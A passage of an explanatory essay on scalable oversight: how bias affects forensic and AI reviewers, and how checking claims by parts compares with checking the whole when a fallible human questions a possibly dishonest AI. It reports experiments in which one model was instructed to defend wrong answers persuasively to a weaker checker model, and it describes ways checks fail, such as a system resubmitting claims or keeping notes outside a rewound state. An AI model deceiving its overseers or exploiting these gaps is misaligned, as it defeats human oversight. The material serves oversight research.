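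Some relevant information can still bias an examiner, including the suspect's fingerprint. In *Cognitive and Contextual Influences in Determination of Latent Fingerprint Suitability*, Fraser-Mackenzie, Dror and Wertheim found that examiners were more likely to consider a crime-scene print good enough to compare if they saw it beside a non-matching print. *Linear sequential unmasking* addresses this by controlling the order in which examiners see information. As *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* explains, the examiner first studies the crime-scene print alone and records its distinctive features. She then sees the suspect's print and can make only limited changes to her first analysis, which she must document. A court can then distinguish what she saw in the crime-scene print alone from what she saw only after the comparison.

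*Biased and Biasing* extends the idea to other investigators, who should start with the most objective and least biasing evidence. For example, a detective would watch the security video before reading the eyewitness statements. The FBI also adopted a more linear approach, partly in response to the Mayfield error.

A laboratory can also appoint a *case manager*, who sees the whole file, deals with the police and gives each examiner only what the task requires. One person then knows how the parts fit together. But if the case manager wrongly considers something irrelevant, the examiner who needs it may never see it.

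Laboratories do not always follow these recommendations. Gardner, Kelley and colleagues (2019), in *Do evidence submission forms expose latent print examiners to task-irrelevant information?*, found that about one in six forms included requests for information with a high potential for bias and no apparent relevance to the comparison. Many examiners also doubt the need for blinding. Kukucka, Kassin and colleagues (2017), in *Cognitive Bias and Blindness*, surveyed 403 examiners in 21 countries and found that fewer than half supported blinding.

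### Where the extra information enters

The formal test covers only the examiner's task, but double counting also depends on how the court uses her report. Gebharter and Sikorski (2026), in *The relevance principle from a causal perspective*, analyse both with a simple causal diagram. One arrow runs from the suspect's guilt to whether the print is his, and another from whether the print is his to the print's appearance. The examiner uses the appearance to judge whose print it is, and the court uses her conclusion to judge guilt. Extra information can enter this diagram at different points.

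| Extra information | What it is connected to | May the examiner use it under the formal test? | May she use it if the court reasons from the diagram? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The suspect had a motive | Guilt, as a cause | No | No |
| DNA on the weapon matches | Guilt, as an effect | No | No |
| The suspect visited the scene on another day | Whose print it is, as a cause | No | No |
| A second examiner's reading of the same print | Whose print it is, as an effect | No | Yes |
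| Contamination of a sample | The sample's condition, as a cause | Yes | Yes |

The last column assumes that the court understands how the findings are connected. If the court instead treats the examiner's conclusion and the extra information as separate evidence, it double-counts whatever they share. For example, the examiner may lower her confidence in a DNA match because of contamination, and the jury may then discount the match again when the defence raises the same problem. For such courts, Gebharter and Sikorski propose a strict rule that examiners use only information the court doesn't have.

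A court that reasons from the diagram can give examiners more freedom. Contamination affects the case for guilt only through the conclusion about whose DNA it is, so the court can leave the question of contamination to the examiner, who understands it better. Gebharter and Sikorski allow an examiner to use extra information if it has no further bearing on guilt once the court knows whose print or DNA it is. They also allow it if a court that had the extra information would learn nothing more about guilt from knowing whose print or DNA it is.

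The formal test can also be too permissive. Suppose an examiner uses belongings found at the scene to judge whether the suspect was there, but someone planted them to frame him. The framing is task-relevant because it explains why the belongings are there. But it also bears directly on guilt, so the examiner and the court would both count it.

The analysis treats the examiner's conclusion as if it settled whose print it is, which is an important simplification. If her report is uncertain, the court still learns something from a second examiner's reading, unless the report already gives the combined strength of both readings. Gebharter and Sikorski also suggest that a crash course in causal reasoning could prepare courts to follow the diagram. This seems optimistic, because participants in Strittmatter and colleagues' experiment recognised dependence but hardly allowed for it.

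### Who should see what in an AI review

These experiments tested forensic examiners, so applying their findings to reviewers of AI claims is an inference. The closest evidence comes from *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025), in which 149 members of the public compared a robber's face with three faces that a recognition program had supposedly found. The program's confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84 were assigned at random, but participants rated the faces' similarity to the robber at an average of 4.2, 3.6 and 3.2 out of 7, respectively. The scores did not affect whom they identified as the robber. In a second task, which paired faces with random biographies, participants most often misidentified as the culprit the person who had supposedly committed similar crimes. This is some reason to hide an AI system's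 confidence, and its other arguments for the root claim, until a reviewer has recorded her own judgement.

In the invented hospital report, suppose the software company has admitted that the update was faulty. This makes it more likely that the update caused the outage. But if the outage began after the update (A), the server log should look the same with or without the admission. The admission should therefore go to whoever combines the verdicts, and not to the reviewer of A. Otherwise, if the log's times are hard to read, she might read them to fit the admission, which would then count twice, once in her verdict and again when the verdicts are combined.

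The maintenance note about the clock is different, because it affects how to read the log. The reviewers of A and B (the update changed the component that failed) both seem to need it. But if both lower their estimates because of the note, each arrives at 64%, and multiplying gives a 41% chance that A and B are both true. The correct figure is 46%, so the review has counted the doubt about the clock twice. There are two ways to avoid this:

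- Both reviewers judge the log as if the clock were right, and the person combining their verdicts allows for the clock once.
- Both reviewers see the note, but the reviewer of B assumes that A is true and knows that both rest on the same log. She then gives 72%, and 64% × 72% is 46%.

The information reviewers need depends on the method, so the recombination rule has to specify who sees what and in which order. The person combining the verdicts also has to know whether one reviewer saw another's verdict, because that changes how much a disagreement counts, as with the two plane-crash experts.

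It may be easier to control what AI reviewers see than what human reviewers see, because a developer can start a new copy of a model for each sub-claim and choose its input. The developer could then keep each copy's verdict from the others, but the copies would still share errors from training.

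## When is checking by parts still better than checking the whole?

Checking by parts is better when each small check has a known chance of exposing a false claim and people do the small checks reliably enough to make up for having to do more of them. Zhang and colleagues make the strongest case for checking by parts, using a mathematical model in which the human checker can make mistakes and the AI may be dishonest.

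### A powerful AI system and a fallible checker

In the model, an AI system with unlimited computing power defends a claim, and a person with limited time and attention questions it. The claim and the records it refers to stay fixed. In each round, the person asks for one detail and checks it. If the detail fails the check, she rejects the claim at once. Each passed check adds evidence, and she accepts the claim when the evidence reaches a level she set beforehand. She also rejects the claim if she runs out of rounds, so a rejection doesn't show that the claim is false.

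The model limits two errors, accepting a false claim and rejecting a true one. Let q be the highest chance that a false claim passes a check that the person carries out correctly, and c the lowest chance that she does carry it out correctly. A false claim then passes with a probability of at most

1 − c(1 − q).

This assumes the worst case, in which each of her mistakes lets a false claim through. If q is 0.38 and c is 0.97, the limit is about 0.4. A true claim passes if the AI system answers adequately and she checks correctly. If the system always answers adequately, a true claim passes with probability at least 0.97.

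| Checks | Chance of accepting a false claim, at most | Chance of accepting a true claim, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 97% |
| 3 | 6% | 91% |
| 4 | 3% | 89% |
| 5 | 1% | 86% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 74% |

Suppose a hospital will tolerate a 5% chance of accepting a false claim and a 15% chance of rejecting a true one. A review of four or five checks meets both targets. If the hospital will tolerate only a 10% chance of rejecting a true claim, no number of checks is certain to meet both targets, because three are too few to stop false claims and four put true ones at too much risk. The hospital then needs better checks or better tools.

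The person starts with an evidence value of 1 and multiplies it by 1/0.4, or 2.5, after each pass. To limit false acceptance to 5%, she needs a value of at least 1/0.05, or 20, which takes four passes. This value is not the odds that the claim is true.

The limits can be multiplied even if the rounds aren't independent, because each limit has to hold whatever happened in earlier rounds. The probabilities of successive steps can be multiplied for the same reason when each assumes the earlier ones. But such a limit is hard to justify. Suppose 40% of reviewers can't recognise a certain kind of error and the others always catch it. On average, reviewers miss it 40% of the time, but a reviewer who misses it once will miss it every time. Five checks by one reviewer therefore leave a 40% chance of accepting the false claim, rather than the 1% found by multiplying the average miss rate across five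 checks. Zhang and colleagues accordingly say that an average success rate is no evidence for the limit they need. The limit also has to hold against an AI system that gives accurate answers in a form that makes them hard to check.

The guarantee covers one review of one claim. If an AI system submits 20 different false claims, and each has an independent 5% chance of being accepted, the chance that at least one is accepted is 64%. This matters for any system that can revise its answer until a reviewer accepts it.

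### Effort, fatigue and expertise

A longer review leaves less effort for each check. In the model, people are more likely to do a check correctly if they have more expertise and put in more effort, and less likely if they have to keep more material in mind. Fatigue limits the number of rounds. In one numerical example, a small budget of effort allows reviews of two to four checks, and a budget nine times as large allows two to ten. Zhang and colleagues chose the formula and numbers as an illustration, not from measurements of people.

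Their main example is a multiplication of two matrices, which are square tables of numbers, here with 20 rows and 20 columns. An AI system reports the product. The person can check it by multiplying the matrices again, or she can use a shortcut that Rusins Freivalds published in 1977:

1. She picks a random list of 20 zeros and ones.
2. She multiplies the second matrix by the list, and then the first matrix by the result.
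3. She multiplies the AI system's reported product by the same list and compares the two answers.

The answers always match if the product is right, and they differ at least half the time if even one entry is wrong. A wrong entry affects the comparison only when the list has a one, rather than a zero, in the matching position. So whatever the rest of the list contains, at most one of those two values can make the answers match despite the error.

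| | Chance of accepting a false claim, at most | Chance of accepting a true claim, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 5% | 90% |
| One full multiplication | 6.2% | 93.8% |
| Five random checks | 3.3% | 91.1% |

The full multiplication would be exact if the person never made a mistake, but in the model she has only a 93.8% chance of doing it correctly. If she makes a mistake in one of five random checks, the other four can still expose a false product. Four checks would leave a 6.5% chance of accepting a false product, and six would accept too few true ones, so only five checks meet both targets.

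The advantage depends on an assumption about mental load. The five checks take 11,700 additions and multiplications, only modestly fewer than the 15,600 for the full multiplication. But the example assigns the full multiplication a load of 0.20 and each small check at most 0.014. If the load of the full multiplication were 0.10, it would meet both targets, with limits of 3.4% and 96.6%. The 6.2% figure is also pessimistic, because a slip in multiplying would usually produce a mismatch rather than make a wrong product look right. Zhang and colleagues say they compare what each method can guarantee, not how often each fails.

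### The chance of exposing a false whole

This method depends on each check having a known chance of revealing that the whole is false. For the matrices, algebra guarantees a chance of one half. Most arguments have no such guarantee. If the only flaw in a claim is in one of its 100 parts, a reviewer who checks five parts at random will miss it 95% of the time. To reduce that to 5%, the reviewer would have to check 95 parts.

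In Zhang and colleagues' example of a conference schedule with 100 requirements, going through the whole list once would be far quicker than checking requirements at random. A reviewer who checks each requirement correctly 90% of the time needs 332 random checks, with repeats allowed, to keep the chance of accepting a faulty schedule below 5%. She may prefer to follow up entries that look suspicious, but those questions have no guaranteed chance of finding a conflict. If only one question in five is random, she needs 1,663 questions in total.

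For the invented hospital report, checking the three sub-claims may have no chance at all of exposing a worn disk as the real cause.

Spot checks work when a conclusion can be false only if many of its parts are wrong. If at least 5% of the parts must be wrong, 59 random checks will find an error with 95% probability, whether there are a thousand parts or a million. In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) tested a method of this kind on calculations that used up to 67 million answers from a program that recognises handwritten digits. Their checker typically looked up only about 76 of the answers. It also returned the AI system to a saved state before each question, so that the system couldn't use earlier questions to adjust its reply. This protection fails if the system can store notes outside the saved state.

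*How to Avoid Debate* suggests making human judgements fit this pattern by rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. That helps with occasional mistakes, but not when everyone makes the same mistake, because these methods treat the human judgements as the standard of correctness.

### Rewriting a proof so that errors spread

One bad line can make a mathematical proof false, but the proof can be rewritten so that a few random checks will probably expose the error. Quanta Magazine's *How Computer Scientists Learned to Reinvent the Proof* (2022) explains this with a restaurant bill for a million people. Checking the total would normally mean adding up every line, but in 1992 six computer scientists proved that a bill of any length can be reformatted so that a few queries are enough. Computer scientists call proofs in such a format *probabilistically checkable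 proofs*.

The rewriting treats the numbers in the proof as points on a curve and adds many more points from the same curve. This spreads an error without anyone having to know which line of the proof is bad. In the simplest case, two numbers fix a straight line. If one is wrong, they fix a different line, and two different lines cross at most once. A list of 1,000 points from the wrong line therefore differs from the correct list in at least 999 places. Longer proofs need more complicated curves, but two different curves of the same kind still agree at relatively few points.

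The checker has no correct list to compare with, so it tests whether a few randomly chosen points satisfy equations that hold along the whole curve only if every step of the original proof is valid. Other random tests confirm that the points lie close to one such curve.

This works because the steps of a formal proof are calculations, and a computer can extend a calculation to the added points. Nobody knows how to do that with ordinary evidence. A reviewer can judge whether a log shows an update at 02:10 and whether a disk was worn, but she has no meaningful question to answer at a point between those two.

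*Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) proves a related limit for calculations that consult a source whose answers follow no pattern. No general method, even one that lets the checker ask follow-up questions, can verify all such calculations while consulting the source much less often than the calculations do. If the result depends on every answer, the checker has to look at practically every answer. Human judgement has patterns, so the proof doesn't exclude shortcuts for particular kinds of evidence. *How to Avoid Debate* gives a method that needs only one query when a suitably simple formula describes the source's answers, but nobody has such a formula for the evidence in a case like the hospital's.

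### When a computer checks every link

For formal proofs, a simpler solution is to have software check every step. Each step either follows from earlier ones or it doesn't, so a million correct steps leave no more doubt about the logic than ten, and the weakest-link rule holds exactly. Shared assumptions can't stay hidden, because the software accepts a step only if it follows from what the proof states. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended.

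Even random checks can be very reliable when a program runs them. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (2026) describes six families of tasks in which AI agents have to prove their answers to a program. The program never rejects a correct proof strategy in five of the families, and its chance of accepting a false claim is below 1 in 8 million in all six.

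The same software can check the logic of an argument from evidence. For the hospital report, a program could confirm that the conclusion follows from the three sub-claims and the side claim that only a change could have caused the outage. It could not establish that the server's clock was right.

### Questioning without a guarantee

In practice, a reviewer often asks whatever seems useful, without knowing how likely the question is to expose an error. Zhang and colleagues studied this kind of questioning between AI models. They used runs published in *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026) and some new ones. One model answered a multiple-choice question and gave a few sub-claims in support. A second model accepted the answer, rejected it or challenged the weakest sub-claim. The table shows how often the second model accepted an answer that the first had never changed. GPQA Diamond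 contains graduate-level science questions, and Humanity's Last Exam is harder.

| Questions | Answering model and checking model | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 7 of 47 (15%) | 101 of 151 (67%) |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | 2 of 45 (4%) | 83 of 153 (54%) |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 3 of 8 (38%) | 109 of 190 (57%) |
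| Humanity's Last Exam | Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 134 of 417 (32%) | 24 of 96 (25%) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 110 of 298 (37%) | 158 of 215 (73%) |

On GPQA Diamond, the checking models from Anthropic and OpenAI stopped most wrong answers but did not accept a third to almost half of the right ones. On the harder questions, Haiku accepted wrong answers at least as often as right ones, perhaps because it knew too little to challenge the wrong ones. The exact figures are uncertain, since Zhang and colleagues report that 94% of the GPQA answers Haiku accepted unchanged were right, while Sedoc and colleagues report 84% for the same two models.

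Zhang and colleagues also gave Sonnet the correct answers to the GPQA questions and told it to defend wrong ones. Haiku accepted 6% of these defences. When they also told Sonnet that its checker was a smaller model and to keep up a convincing defence, Haiku accepted 9%, but the difference could be due to chance. Both rates are below the 15% for Sonnet's honest mistakes. One likely reason is that the honest mistakes were on questions difficult for both models, whereas the deliberate ones covered the whole test.

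These runs can't show how well people would do because they don't reproduce human attention, fatigue or sense of responsibility. They also don't test the mathematical guarantee, because the checking models asked free-form questions instead of running checks with a known chance of exposing an error. Zhang and colleagues propose an experiment in which three groups of people review the same claims with the same total effort. One group would check each claim in a single pass, another would check parts using a fixed set of evidence, and the third would check parts and request evidence as needed. Comparing the groups would separate the benefit of splitting a claim from the benefit of asking questions about it.
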